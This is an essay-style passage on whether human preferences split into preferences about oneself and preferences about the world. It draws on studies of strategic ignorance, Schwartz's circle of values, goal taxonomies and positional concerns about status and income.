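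Suppose a man isn't sure whether he is generous. If he gives £20 to a street collector, he has some evidence that he is, and he may give partly to get that evidence. Economists call this self-signalling. It can work even though he knows why he gave, because people forget their reasons sooner than their actions. A year later he may remember giving the £20 but not that he did it to feel better about himself. If he remembered his motives perfectly, he would learn nothing new about himself from the gift.

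The theory could explain the anger at Robert, the hospital manager who took a long time to decide whether to save Johnny. If hesitating over a child's life is a sign of bad character, people will not want to see themselves do it. They may avoid even thinking about certain trade-offs, whatever they would decide.

People protect flattering beliefs about their intelligence too. In a study by David Eil and Justin Rao, participants took an IQ test and then received several clues about their rank. They revised their beliefs more or less correctly after good news but too little after bad news. When the ranking had nothing to do with them, they treated good and bad news alike. Those who thought they were near the top would then pay to learn their exact rank, while those who thought they were near the bottom wanted to be paid to hear it. Learning their rank would not have changed their intelligence,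 so they must have cared about what they believed.

### Choosing not to know

The same thing can happen with generosity. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to choose between two ways of paying themselves and somebody else:

| | Chooser gets | Other person gets, if their interests conflict | Other person gets, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
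| **Option B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74 per cent took option B, giving up a dollar so that the other person got four more. Other choosers did not know whether there was a conflict, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56 per cent clicked it, and 87 per cent of those who didn't took option A.

A chooser who wanted the other person to have more money would click the button, and so would one who wanted to *be* generous, since she can't know which option is generous until she looks. Those who chose not to look seem to have wanted to keep thinking of themselves as generous while taking the extra dollar. Like Batson's students with the coin, they placed some value on the appearance of morality. Nozick's distinction between being brave and feeling brave evidently applies to generosity too.

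Dana and his colleagues offered the button to just 32 people, but later studies support their finding. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants, of whom 40 per cent avoided learning how their choices would affect others. In one replication, 53 per cent of participants did so even though the experimenters couldn't link them to their choices, so they can't have been protecting their reputations.

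Self-image explains only part of the avoidance. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler ran a version in which the chooser's share went to a third person. Choosers then had no selfish reason to stay ignorant, yet many still didn't click the button, perhaps because they were confused or not paying attention. By comparing the two versions, Exley and Kessler estimated that self-image accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance.

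The wish not to know also seems rather weak. Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech gave people an envelope that contained either a $10 donation to charity or nothing. They could take about $2.50 for themselves or donate whatever was in the envelope, and they could look inside first. Slightly less than half refused to look when looking was free, but only about 30 per cent refused when refusing cost ten cents. In an experiment by Zachary Grossman, almost nobody avoided the information if they had to actively choose ignorance instead of just not pressing a button.

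This doesn't fit well with Armstrong's view that people are reluctant to trade away preferences about who they are. But he might say that these people wanted only to think well of themselves, and that a wish to be generous would have been harder to trade away. The 56 per cent who clicked may include people with that wish, although some were probably just curious.

### Can people act against all their own preferences?

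All these models assume that people do whatever best satisfies their preferences, once we count the right things. Amartya Sen thought even this might be false. In 1985 he separated three assumptions that economists tend to treat as one when they describe people as self-interested.

Amartya Sen used the term "self-centred welfare" for the assumption that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes. This assumption fails if news of a famine makes her unhappy. If she sends money just to stop feeling unhappy, she may still satisfy a second assumption, "self-welfare goal", that she aims only at her own welfare. A doctor who risks her life for her patients' sake does not satisfy the second assumption, but she may satisfy a third, "self-goal choice", that each of her choices serves her own goals, whatever they are.

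Sen argues that people can violate self-goal choice when they identify with a group and follow its rules. For example, a fisherman may live in a village that has agreed to limit each day's catch. He wants more fish for his family, and one extra basket would make no difference to the stock. Taking it would better serve all his goals, selfish and unselfish, yet he keeps to the limit because the village does.

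Akerlof and Kranton would say that the fisherman would lose some of his identity by cheating, so keeping to the limit does serve one of his goals. One can always add a term like this to a utility function. Understanding Society's *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012) agrees with them that identity and norms affect what people do, but doubts that adding identity "utilities" to a larger utility function adequately represents this. The fisherman's case suggests why. He may think that the agreement settles the matter, and so may not be comparing the pain of cheating with the value of a basket of fish.

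If Sen is right, dividing preferences into two kinds would leave out some of the reasons people act. The division might still cover all their preferences, but anyone inferring those preferences from people's choices would sometimes get them wrong.

Another of Sen's examples suggests a reply. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he would not take it himself. Everyone would sit in the same places either way, so his reluctance isn't about the others' comfort. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, argues that a more careful description of the guest's wants can explain this, using Lewis's idea that people can want to have certain properties. The guest wants to sit in the best chair and also wants not to be the person who grabs it. The fisherman may likewise want not to be someone who breaks an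 agreement. That would be an ordinary preference about himself, and he need not be weighing any pain against the fish.

### Separate terms or separate preferences?

We can't determine from the formulas alone how many kinds of preference people have. As long as Paul's categories and prescriptions stay the same, we can replace *I* in his utility function with the formula for *I*. The identity term then disappears, leaving a function of what he does and what other people do. This new function makes the same predictions, including that he will harass Christine. We can also rewrite Andreoni's model in terms of the donor's own gift and everyone else's, without mentioning the total.

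Akerlof and Kranton's identity term becomes useful when the prescriptions change. If society stops regarding carpentry as men's work, the model predicts that Christine's and Paul's losses will both shrink and that more women will become carpenters. Something like this happened in other occupations. Between 1970 and 1990, women rose from 24.6 to 52.7 per cent of American accountants and auditors, and from 4.5 to 24.5 per cent of lawyers. Akerlof and Kranton attribute such changes mainly to the women's movement, since technology had changed little in most of these jobs. Laws against discrimination may also have contributed. But even if they are right, this shows that preferences about work depend on ideas about men and women, not that those preferences have two separable parts.

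There is better evidence that donors distinguish between the total given and their own gift. An experimenter can change either one while holding the other fixed, and people respond to both changes. The students who bought books for a child behaved as though they cared about both the child's needs and their own part in meeting them, and the balance between the two shifted in the direction the model predicted.

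However, to estimate the two weights, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues had to assume that satisfaction from the total and satisfaction from the gift simply add up. That is reasonable for someone who wants the child to have books and also enjoys giving. It does not fit the woman filling sandbags who wants everyone to do a fair share, because how much she wants to do depends on how much her neighbours do. She might be unhappy doing much less than them or much more. *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*) can represent her preference, because the total and her own contribution together determine what everyone else has contributed, but no formula that adds a term for the total to a term for her own contribution can represent it.

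## Do surveys of values find two groups?

Economists choose the terms of a formula in advance, so they cannot use a two-term formula to discover how many kinds of preference people have. Psychologists can assume less by asking many people about many values or goals and looking at which answers correlate. If preferences about oneself and preferences about the world differ in kind, the answers might fall into two groups without anyone sorting them first.

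### What two groups would look like

Suppose a few hundred people rate how important it is to them to be rich, to be admired, to see poverty end and to see forests survive. If the people who care more about riches also tend to care more about admiration, those two ratings are positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that neither helps to predict the other, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

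A survey with 57 questions produces 1,596 pairwise correlations, so researchers need ways to summarise them. Multidimensional scaling places the items on a map, with strongly correlated items close together. Factor analysis estimates a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations, such as a concern for status that raises people's ratings of both riches and admiration. Cluster analysis joins the most similar items into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, to form a tree.

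If there were two kinds of preference, a map of the survey items would show two clusters with a gap between them, and a tree would show two main branches. The items could instead form a continuous circle. The table illustrates both cases with six values, A to F, and a line separating A, B and C from D, E and F. It shows invented correlations for two separate groups, and the correlations for an ideal circle on which the six values are evenly spaced and the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them.

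| Pair | Two separate groups | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, neighbours on the same side of the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C, at the two ends of the same side | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C and D, neighbours on different sides | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and D, directly opposite each other | 0 | −1 |

On the circle, C has more in common with D, which is across the line, than with A, which is on the same side as C. A line through any other part of the circle would divide the values just as well.

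### Schwartz's circle

A 2026 review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of values was the most commonly used. He defines values as goals, such as security and independence, that apply across situations and guide a person's life. We can therefore learn about very general preferences from his surveys, but not much about particular ones, such as a liking for blue ties or a father's wish that his daughter win an award.

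*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) lists ten types of value: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. Benevolence is concern for people one knows well, and universalism is concern for everybody and for nature. Schwartz uses "self-direction" to mean independence of thought and action, which is narrower than preferences about oneself. Wanting to be independent and wanting to be obedient are both preferences about oneself, but Schwartz places them on opposite sides of the circle in which he arranges the values.

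Values that people can easily pursue together sit close to each other on the circle, and conflicting values sit opposite each other. Someone seeking personal success may have less time to help others, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Two axes summarise these conflicts. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

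To test this, Schwartz and researchers in 44 countries asked 25,863 people, mostly teachers and students, to rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. He made a separate map for each of 97 samples. The axis of openness and conservation appeared in 96 of them, and the axis of self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94, but only ten samples matched the exact order of the ten types. Neighbouring types often overlapped, as expected if values blend into each other. Schwartz called his boundaries between types "conceptually convenient decisions about where one fuzzy set ends and another begins".

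*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. Its questionnaire describes people in single sentences, such as "Being wealthy is important to him", and asks respondents how similar each person is to them. In 15 samples from ten countries (6,059 people), most of the 19 values formed their own regions on the maps, but benevolence and universalism had swapped places in all 15 samples.

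Schwartz later changed the theoretical order to fit the data. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) then tested the new order on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, and their combined map reproduced it exactly. When they compared each group's map with the combined one, all 49 matched closely in one direction and 40 in the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match in the second direction. Most of the samples were recruited for convenience, so they do not represent whole countries. Still, the circle is unlikely to be an accident, because it keeps appearing in such varied samples.

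If values do form a circle, there is no single correct number of groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare values to colours, which blend into one another. Schwartz and colleagues say their results support dividing the circle into 19, ten, four or even two parts. However, their example of a two-part division separates growth from self-protection, which has little to do with whether a preference is about oneself. For example, a woman's wishes to be creative and to be safe fall on opposite sides of this division, though both are about her.

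Finer divisions also predicted people's opinions somewhat better. Schwartz and colleagues asked people whether it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money. The ten broad values explained 14.3 per cent of the differences in their answers, and a selection from the 19 narrower ones explained 16.5 per cent. A learner that kept only two categories would presumably lose some of this information.

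### Personal and social focus

Schwartz divides his circle of values in a way that resembles the split between self-directed and world-directed preferences. *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* contains an early version of this division, classifying values by whether they serve individualistic or collectivist interests. In the 2012 theory, values with a personal focus concern outcomes for oneself, and values with a social focus concern outcomes for other people or established institutions.

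Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, draws the line slightly differently, between values that mainly govern how people express their own interests and characteristics and values that mainly govern how they relate to others and affect others' interests. This distinction depends partly on whose interests are at stake, so it is closer to the target of a preference than to its object.

As a result, many preferences on the social side are about the person who holds them. One of the portraits describes a man who thinks it important to follow rules even when no one is watching. He wants to follow the rules himself, and somebody else's obedience would not satisfy him. Schwartz puts this value on the social side because rules protect other people and institutions. He puts humility there too, although wanting to be humble is clearly a preference about oneself.

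Only five of the questionnaire's 57 portraits plainly describe a preference about the world, meaning something that could come about without the person playing any part in it. Three belong to societal security and are about wanting one's country to protect itself, the state to be strong enough to defend its citizens, and society to be orderly and stable. The other two belong to universalism and are about wanting everyone in the world to have equal opportunities and everyone to be treated justly. A few others, such as the one about protecting the natural environment, could be read either way.

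If being about the world made these preferences alike, the five portraits should lie close together on the circle. But tradition, obedience to rules, tact and humility lie between societal security and concern for equality, and most of those four concern the person's own behaviour. Five portraits are too few for a good test, but they give no sign of a separate group of preferences about the world.

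### Values near the line

If there were two kinds of value, we might expect a gap where the line crosses the circle. In the 1994 study, Schwartz looked for large gaps on his maps, which could have meant that he had overlooked some values, and found none. But in 2012 he and his colleagues reported that earlier maps had often shown a gap between power and security. This is one of the two places where the line crossed the original circle, because power has a personal focus and Schwartz counted security as mainly social.

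The researchers filled the gap by adding questions about "face", which means maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation. One portrait describes a man who thinks it important that nobody ever shame him. Like the teacher's wish for respect, his wish is about how other people treat him. People do hold such values, so the gap showed only that the earlier surveys had included too few questions about them. But this also means that the map depends on which questions are included. A researcher who left out every awkward case could make a continuous circle look like two separate groups.

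Researchers disagree about where borderline values such as face and humility belong. Schwartz and Cieciuch put face with the conservation values and humility with self-transcendence, because people's ratings correlated that way in most of the groups they studied. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a 2025 study that used the same questionnaire in Poland, puts face with self-enhancement and humility with conservation.

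Humility is also hard to measure. Schwartz and Cieciuch checked how consistently people answered the three questions about each value, and wanted a score of at least 0.60. The humility questions reached this in only four of the 49 groups, and the personal security questions in 16. They suggest that humility combines restraining oneself with putting others first, so similar questions may not capture all of it.

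Security is the most useful case for testing the split, because it includes a preference about oneself and a preference about society on the same topic. A person may want to live in secure surroundings and also want their country to be safe from its enemies. The 2012 theory places the division between these two preferences, which it calls personal and societal security. Schwartz (2022) still calls security as a whole a "boundary value", because it concerns both one's own interests and other people's.

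There is good evidence that preferences for societal security and personal security relate differently to people's attitudes and age. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued societal security more were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences. How much they valued personal security made no difference. In an Italian sample, older people valued societal security more than younger people did (a correlation of 0.25), while personal security was only weakly correlated with age (0.09).

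At least for security, knowing whether someone wants it for himself or for society helps predict his opinions. The two preferences are distinct, but not sharply separated. They are usually next to each other on the circle, and people who value one highly tend to value the other too.

A recent survey in China suggests that the line between the two groups can move. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found the expected circle of values overall. But both kinds of security lay near universalism, among the values that concern other people's welfare. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see their own safety as tied to everyone else's.

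Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the map, so it needs a separate test. Unreliable answers probably don't explain the result, because respondents answered the personal security questions fairly consistently (0.68). If they are right, a man in Chongqing who says his personal security is extremely important may be thinking partly about his neighbourhood or his country, though we couldn't tell this from his rating.

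Concern for nature causes a different problem, because it is not clear whether it counts as a personal or a social value. *When cultures clash* left it out of its survey of attitudes towards migrants partly for this reason. Someone may want a remote forest to survive, but not for her own sake or anyone else's. That is a very clear preference about the world, yet it has no obvious place in a division based on whose interests a value serves.

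### Caring and being relied on

Schwartz and colleagues also divided benevolence into "caring" and "dependability", which came close to separating a wish about others from a wish about oneself. The caring questions are about looking after the well-being of people one is close to, and the dependability questions are about being a trustworthy friend on whom others can rely. For example, a woman whose brother is ill may want him to be looked after, and may also want to be the person he calls.

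The two values change differently with age. In combined data from nine samples, older people valued caring slightly more than younger people did (0.13) and dependability slightly less (−0.10). Schwartz and colleagues suggest that as people grow older, they still need close emotional bonds but have less need for others to rely on them.

The correlations are small, and the survey compared people of different ages at one time, so the difference might reflect generation rather than age. The questions about caring are also partly about oneself, since a person who thinks it important to help the people dear to him wants to do the helping. They don't measure whether he would be just as happy if someone else, such as a nurse, helped them instead.

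The two values are normally neighbours, but Wang and colleagues found them on opposite sides of the circle in China, with dependability between self-enhancement and conservation. They explain that being trustworthy in China may be a way both to succeed and to fulfil one's social duties. This suggests that wanting to be relied on can be distinct from wanting others to do well. The evidence is tentative, because people answered the dependability questions less consistently (a consistency score of 0.55), which makes dependability's position on the circle less certain.

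### Longer lists of goals

Schwartz chose values to fit a theory he already had. Other psychologists have started with longer lists of goals, or asked people different questions about them, and none has found exactly the two groups that Armstrong's plan requires.

Grouzet, Lau and colleagues (2005) studied 11 types of goal among 1,854 undergraduates from 15 cultures. The *Aspiration Index Overview* lists them as financial success, image, popularity, conformity, safety, physical health, hedonism, self-acceptance, affiliation, community feeling and spirituality. These goals also formed a circle. One axis ran from extrinsic goals, such as money and image, to intrinsic ones, such as self-acceptance and affiliation. The other ran from physical goals, such as pleasure, to self-transcendent ones, such as spirituality.

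Neither axis separates preferences about oneself from preferences about the world. Wanting to be rich and wanting to accept oneself as one is are at opposite ends of the first axis, though both are preferences about oneself. The "self-transcendent" goals on the second axis include wanting to grow spiritually, which is also a preference about oneself. Of the 11 types of goal, only community feeling seems to be mainly about other people's lives.

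The circle of goals may also be less stable than Schwartz's. Górnik-Durose and Jach, in *The Structure of Goal Contents Revisited*, tried to confirm the goal circle in nine Polish samples. *Intrinsic – Extrinsic – Transcendent* (2017) reports that it fitted Polish data rather poorly and proposes three groups instead.

All these studies analysed how important people found each goal. In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) argue that importance ratings show how people divide their time and effort, but not how motives are related in meaning. For example, a parent may rate a steady income and her children's health as equally important without thinking that they are the same sort of goal. Researchers can find out how people classify motives by asking them which ones are similar.

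Ada Chulef, Stephen Read and David Walsh had already asked each participant to sort 135 goals into groups, putting together those that seemed to belong together. They then used cluster analysis to turn the groups into a tree. They did not divide the tree into explicit levels, so it has no definite number of top groups.

Talevich and colleagues repeated the exercise online with 161 motives and a wider range of people. They included more things that people want to avoid, which earlier researchers had often neglected. Their tree has five levels. The top level has three groups, which they call meaning, communion and agency. These divide into nine smaller groups, including morality and virtue, family, health, and financial and occupational success.

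Agency and communion don't correspond neatly to preferences about oneself and preferences about others, because communion is mostly about relationships. A lonely man who wants friends wants something for himself that he cannot have without other people. Meaning would not fit wholly into either group. Being a good person and making the world more just naturally belong together because both concern morality, but only the first is necessarily about oneself.

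In 2020 Benjamin Wilkowski and colleagues compiled a list of human goals from the dictionary, starting with English nouns, and found four broad groups: prominence, inclusiveness, the prevention of negative outcomes, and tradition. Prominence includes many wishes about one's own standing, but goals about tradition can concern oneself or the world. People can want to uphold a tradition themselves, want it to survive without them, or both.

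| Researchers | What people judged | Broadest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | How similar they were to people with certain values | Four regions of a circle |
| Grouzet and colleagues | How important 11 types of goal were | A circle with two axes |
| Chulef, Read and Walsh | Which of 135 goals were similar | A tree with no explicit levels |
| Talevich and colleagues | Which of 161 motives were similar | Meaning, communion, agency |
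| Wilkowski and colleagues | Goals named by English nouns | Prominence, inclusiveness, prevention, tradition |

These researchers disagree about the number of groups, partly because they used different lists and asked different questions. But they all found that goals with related topics or motives tend to group together. For example, a wish to be fair and a wish for a fair society are likely to fall in the same group, even though only the first is about oneself.

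### Why correlations cannot settle the question

The split could still be real even though the surveys did not find it, because correlations show which preferences occur in the same people, not what those preferences are about. People who want the hungry to be fed, a preference about the world, probably also want to be generous, a preference about themselves, since a kind person would want both. Preferences of the same kind can also conflict, as wanting to be humble conflicts with wanting to be admired.

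The opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence is also easy to misunderstand. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from all her answers. Suppose a woman rates wealth 5 and equality 6, while a man rates them 2 and 3. If her average over the whole survey is 5 and his is 2, both score 0 for wealth and 1 for equality, even though she rated both values three points higher than he did.

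The adjusted scores therefore measure priorities. If a person's score for one value goes up, their scores for others must go down. Such scores can show that ambitious people rank caring about others lower among their own values, but not that they care less about others than unambitious people do. Schwartz and colleagues also found the circle in unadjusted ratings in 2012, so the subtraction doesn't create it. But the subtraction can make values look more opposed than they are. *Navigating Motivation* found that motives of agency and communion were opposed, but notes that much other research has found them independent, so that a person can be high in both.

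The wording of the questions also leaves people's motives unclear. If a man says it is important to him to help the people dear to him, his rating doesn't show whether he wants them to be well, wants to be helpful, or both. It also doesn't show for whose sake he wants it, so such ratings cannot separate egoism from altruism, two of the four motives Batson lists.

Changing a value from a noun to an adjective is not enough to separate preferences about the world from preferences about oneself. Schwartz (1994) describes a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values phrased both ways. The teachers gave both versions almost the same importance, and both had almost the same place on the map, even though "honesty" could suggest something one wants to see in the world and "honest" a quality of one's own. The teachers may well have taken "honesty" to mean their own honesty.

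Asking people to make choices removes some of the vagueness. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* includes nine questions in which people choose how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. The answers show how much people will give up so that a stranger gets more, but not whether they do so because they want the stranger to have more or because they want to be generous.

### Questions that would separate the two

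A better survey would cover many topics and, for each one, ask separately about the result and about the respondent's part in it. It would word each question to rule out the other preference.

| Topic | The result | One's own part |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunger** | How much do you want everyone in your town to have enough to eat, even if you do nothing to bring it about? | How much do you want to be someone who feeds hungry people, even if they would be fed without you? |
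| **Nature** | How much do you want the forest to survive, even if you never help to protect it? | How much do you want to help protect the forest, even if it would survive anyway? |
| **Knowledge** | How much do you want people to understand black holes, even if you never do? | How much do you want to understand black holes, even if others already do? |

If the split describes how people's preferences are organised, the answers in each column should correlate. Someone who cares a lot about having a part in feeding the hungry should also care more than most people about having a part in protecting the forest. If topics matter more, the answers in each row should correlate, and people who love forests will want both to help protect them and to see them protected. Both could be partly true, and factor analysis could estimate how much of the pattern comes from each.

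To identify the target of each preference, the survey would also have to ask people for whose sake they want each thing. People may not know, or may give the answer that sounds best, so this question would be less reliable than the others.

Respondents should also be able to say that a question separates things they want only together. The daughter who wants her family to sing before dinner might have no answer if asked how much she wants to sing even if nobody joins in, or how much she wants the others to sing even if she stays silent. In the existing surveys, she could only have said how important family traditions are to her. If many people said, about many topics, that they wanted such things only together, that would be direct evidence that some preferences belong to both kinds.

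## Is wanting status about oneself or about others?

The wish to rank higher than other people may also be a preference about both oneself and the world, and it is much more common than the wish to sing with one's family. Armstrong proposed removing preferences for others to suffer, but admitted that the rule would be tricky to define. He asked what "the clear difference" is between wanting higher status for oneself and wanting other people to have lower status.

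### One set of choices, two descriptions

Suppose a woman cares about her income and also about how far it exceeds the incomes of the people around her. We can write her satisfaction as

*a* × (own income) + *b* × (own income − others' income)

where *a* is the weight she gives to money for what it buys and *b* the weight she gives to her lead. Multiplying this out gives

(*a* + *b*) × (own income) − *b* × (others' income)

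The top line could be read as saying that she wants money and wants to be ahead, and the bottom line as saying that she wants money and wants other people to have less of it. Both lines give every situation the same score, so we can't tell from her choices between incomes which description is right.

In *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, Solnick and Hemenway (2005) asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 where others earn $25,000, or $100,000 where others earn $200,000. Prices are the same, so the higher salary buys twice as much. Under the formula, the lower salary scores higher if 50*a* + 25*b* is greater than 100*a* − 100*b*, or equivalently if *b*/*a* is more than 0.4. The table gives the scores, in thousands, for a woman whose *a* is 1 and whose *b* is 0.5.

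| Description | $50,000, others $25,000 | $100,000, others $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants money and a lead** | 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| **She wants money and wants others to have less** | 75 − 12.5 = 62.5 | 150 − 100 = 50 |

She takes the lower salary under either description. But suppose we follow Armstrong's suggestion and delete any wish for others to have less. If we described her as wanting a lead over others, there is nothing to delete, and she still takes $50,000. If we described her as wanting others to have less, we delete the last term, the scores become 75 and 150, and she takes $100,000.

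Experimenters could vary a charity's total and a donor's own gift separately, but nobody can change this woman's lead while holding both incomes fixed.

### What people chose

In one of the surveys, 33 per cent chose the lower salary. When all four amounts were four times as large, 48 per cent did. The formula does not predict this change, because multiplying every income by four leaves the threshold at 0.4. Perhaps extra money matters less to people who imagine already having $200,000, so a lead over others counts for relatively more.

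Economists call a good positional if its value depends on how much of it a person has compared with others. *Priority and Position* gives the example of the opera singer Maria Callas, who had to lose standing for her rivals to gain it. Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared most about relative position for attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least for holiday time. People also cared more about their relative income and home size than about their relative health and safety.

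Later estimates of how much people care about relative income vary. *With whom, and about what, do we compare?* (Mageli, Mannberg and Heen, 2021) cites a study by Francisco Alpizar and colleagues in which about 45 per cent of the value of extra income came from having more than others. In the formula, this share is *b*/(*a* + *b*), and anyone whose share is above 29 per cent should take the lower salary. The average person in Alpizar's study would therefore have taken the lower salary, which two thirds of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents rejected.

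The question about salaries also has a flaw. Someone who dislikes inequality might choose $50,000 because the gap between her and other people is then $25,000 instead of $100,000. In *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, Celse (2012) argues that the apparent taste for status comes from a design that doesn't separate it from a taste for equality. One remedy is to add a third option in which everyone earns $50,000. Someone who wants equality would choose this option, while someone who wants to be ahead would still choose to earn twice as much as her neighbours. In *Keeping up with the Joneses*, Celse and his colleagues (2021) report that most people had egalitarian preferences about several aspects of health.

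All these choices are hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Fewer people would probably give up $50,000 a year than say they would.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Experiments with real money avoid that problem. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Participants earned money by betting, but the two in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet received larger stakes and an extra gift. After the betting, these two had an average of about £11 each, and the other two about £6. Everyone could then pay to destroy, or "burn", anyone else's winnings. Burning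 a pound cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and nobody could gain money by doing it.

In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of participants burned some of other people's money, and the average participant lost nearly half of her earnings. This is hard to explain unless the burners wanted other people to have less money. But the burning fits both descriptions of our status-seeker, since it both lowers other people's incomes and improves her relative position.

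The details fit neither description very well. If a participant compares herself with the average of the three others, burning a pound of their money lowers that average by a third of a pound. With Alpizar's 45 per cent, this is worth 15p to her, so she should burn when it costs her 10p per pound but not when it costs 25p. Participants did burn less at 25p, but the price did not affect whether they burned at all.

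Participants also cared where the money came from. Those who had received no gift burned others' gift money much more readily than others' betting winnings, though a pound of either put them equally far behind. Zizzo and Oswald conclude that these participants were considering who deserved the money. A wish that nobody should keep an undeserved gift is about the world, and a person could have the same wish about two strangers.

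Those who *had* received gifts tended to burn the winnings from bets more, perhaps because they expected the others to attack them. One wrote that he knew the others would "fry" him, "So I fried them first". In a related experiment, Zizzo carried out the decisions of only one player, picked at random, which removed the reason to strike first. The results were broadly similar, so fear of attack can't explain most of the burning.

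The burners could not have been hoping for admiration, because screens hid the participants from each other, their decisions were anonymous, and each person saw only her own final balance. If they wanted to be ahead, they wanted it even though the other participants would not know.

### Moving to a smaller pond

A person who wants a better position can also get one by changing whom she compares herself with. Suppose an engineer is the weakest in a brilliant team and moves to a firm where she is the best. She has risen, but nobody in her old team has lost anything. If she had wanted her old colleagues to do worse, the move would not have helped her.

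People do seem to want high standing within their own group, even if the group itself is less prestigious. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review of research on status, describes studies by Andy Yap and others that offered participants a choice between two imaginary employers. One had middling status but held the participant's profession in high regard. The other was more prestigious but considered the profession only moderately important. Most people preferred the first. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1985 that firms rely on this preference, with the most productive employees accepting less pay than their work is worth in return for keeping their high rank.

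Even if the engineer wants the people around her to be less able, whoever they are, that wish still refers to her. Unlike the traveller's wish for the stranger to recover, it is not about how anyone's life should go.

*Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result with credit cards. The researchers worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum card was open only to new customers who earned at least $35,500 a year, far above the median. They offered 835 existing customers either the platinum card or an upgrade with the same benefits on an ordinary-looking card. At the same price, 21.0 per cent of those offered the platinum card accepted it, compared with 13.7 per cent of those offered the plain one. Owners were especially likely to use the platinum card in bars and restaurants, and 48 per cent of those who paid for a restaurant meal with it gave up discounts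 or cash back on another card they had.

The researchers then offered 93 platinum customers a more expensive "diamond" card that did nothing extra. They told some of them, truthfully, that the bank had recently let people with lower incomes have the platinum card. In this small sample, 41 per cent of the customers who heard this took the diamond card, compared with 22 per cent of the others. A customer who merely resented the newcomers would have had no reason to buy a diamond card, since buying one does not take a platinum card away from anyone, but a customer who wanted people to be able to tell him apart from them would.

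In 2001 Norway's tax records became easy to search online, and anyone could look up a neighbour's income. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then widened by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. The website changed what people knew about incomes but not the incomes themselves, so the formula predicts no effect. Some people may have been troubled to discover that they were poorer than they had thought, regardless of anyone else's opinion, while others may have minded what their neighbours thought of them now that their incomes were easy to look up.

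### Prestige and dominance

So far "status" has meant having more than others, but psychologists usually use the word differently. Anderson and colleagues define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone because she seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. Other researchers call this prestige. Dominance, by contrast, is influence gained by making others afraid. A manager who owes his job to his uncle can make his staff obey him even if he has no prestige among them.

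Theorists disagree about what earns people a high rank. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, distinguish theories based on competence, theories based on conflict, and theories that allow both routes. For the present question, it matters more that the two routes lead to different things to want. The teacher who wants his colleagues' respect might have any of four wishes:

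| What the teacher wants | Could it come true without him? | Must anyone rank below him? |
|---|---|---|
| **Respect:** his colleagues think well of him | No | No |
| **High prestige:** they freely defer to him more than to most | No | Yes |
| **Dominance:** they give way because they fear him | No | Yes |
| **Spite:** they do badly | Yes | No |

Only the spiteful wish is purely about other people. The other three are self-centred in Broad's sense, but they involve his colleagues in very different ways. Everyone in a staff room can respect everyone else, but they can't all have more prestige than most. Prestige also depends on his colleagues' regard, and although he can bully them into praising him, he can't force them to think well of him. A teacher who wants prestige therefore has some reason to be useful to the people he wants to outrank, while one who wants dominance only needs to be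 able to hurt them.

This partly answers Armstrong. A rule against harmful preferences could reasonably exclude a wish to dominate, because it includes a wish for others to submit against their will. A wish for prestige doesn't include that, but the rule would still be hard to apply to the teacher's wish for *more* prestige than his colleagues, because that requires them to have less than he does.

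Anderson and colleagues argue that people want status as an end in itself, not only for what it brings. If it were just a means to being liked, for example, we could classify the wish to be liked instead. In studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours, people with higher status were happier, even after the researchers accounted for how accepted and liked they felt. People also seek status in ways that put their popularity at risk, such as promoting themselves or refusing to ask for help. In an experiment by Bernardo Huberman and colleagues, people in five countries gave up money for applause. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would forgo a pay rise for a grander job title, such as "data storage specialist" instead of "filing clerk".

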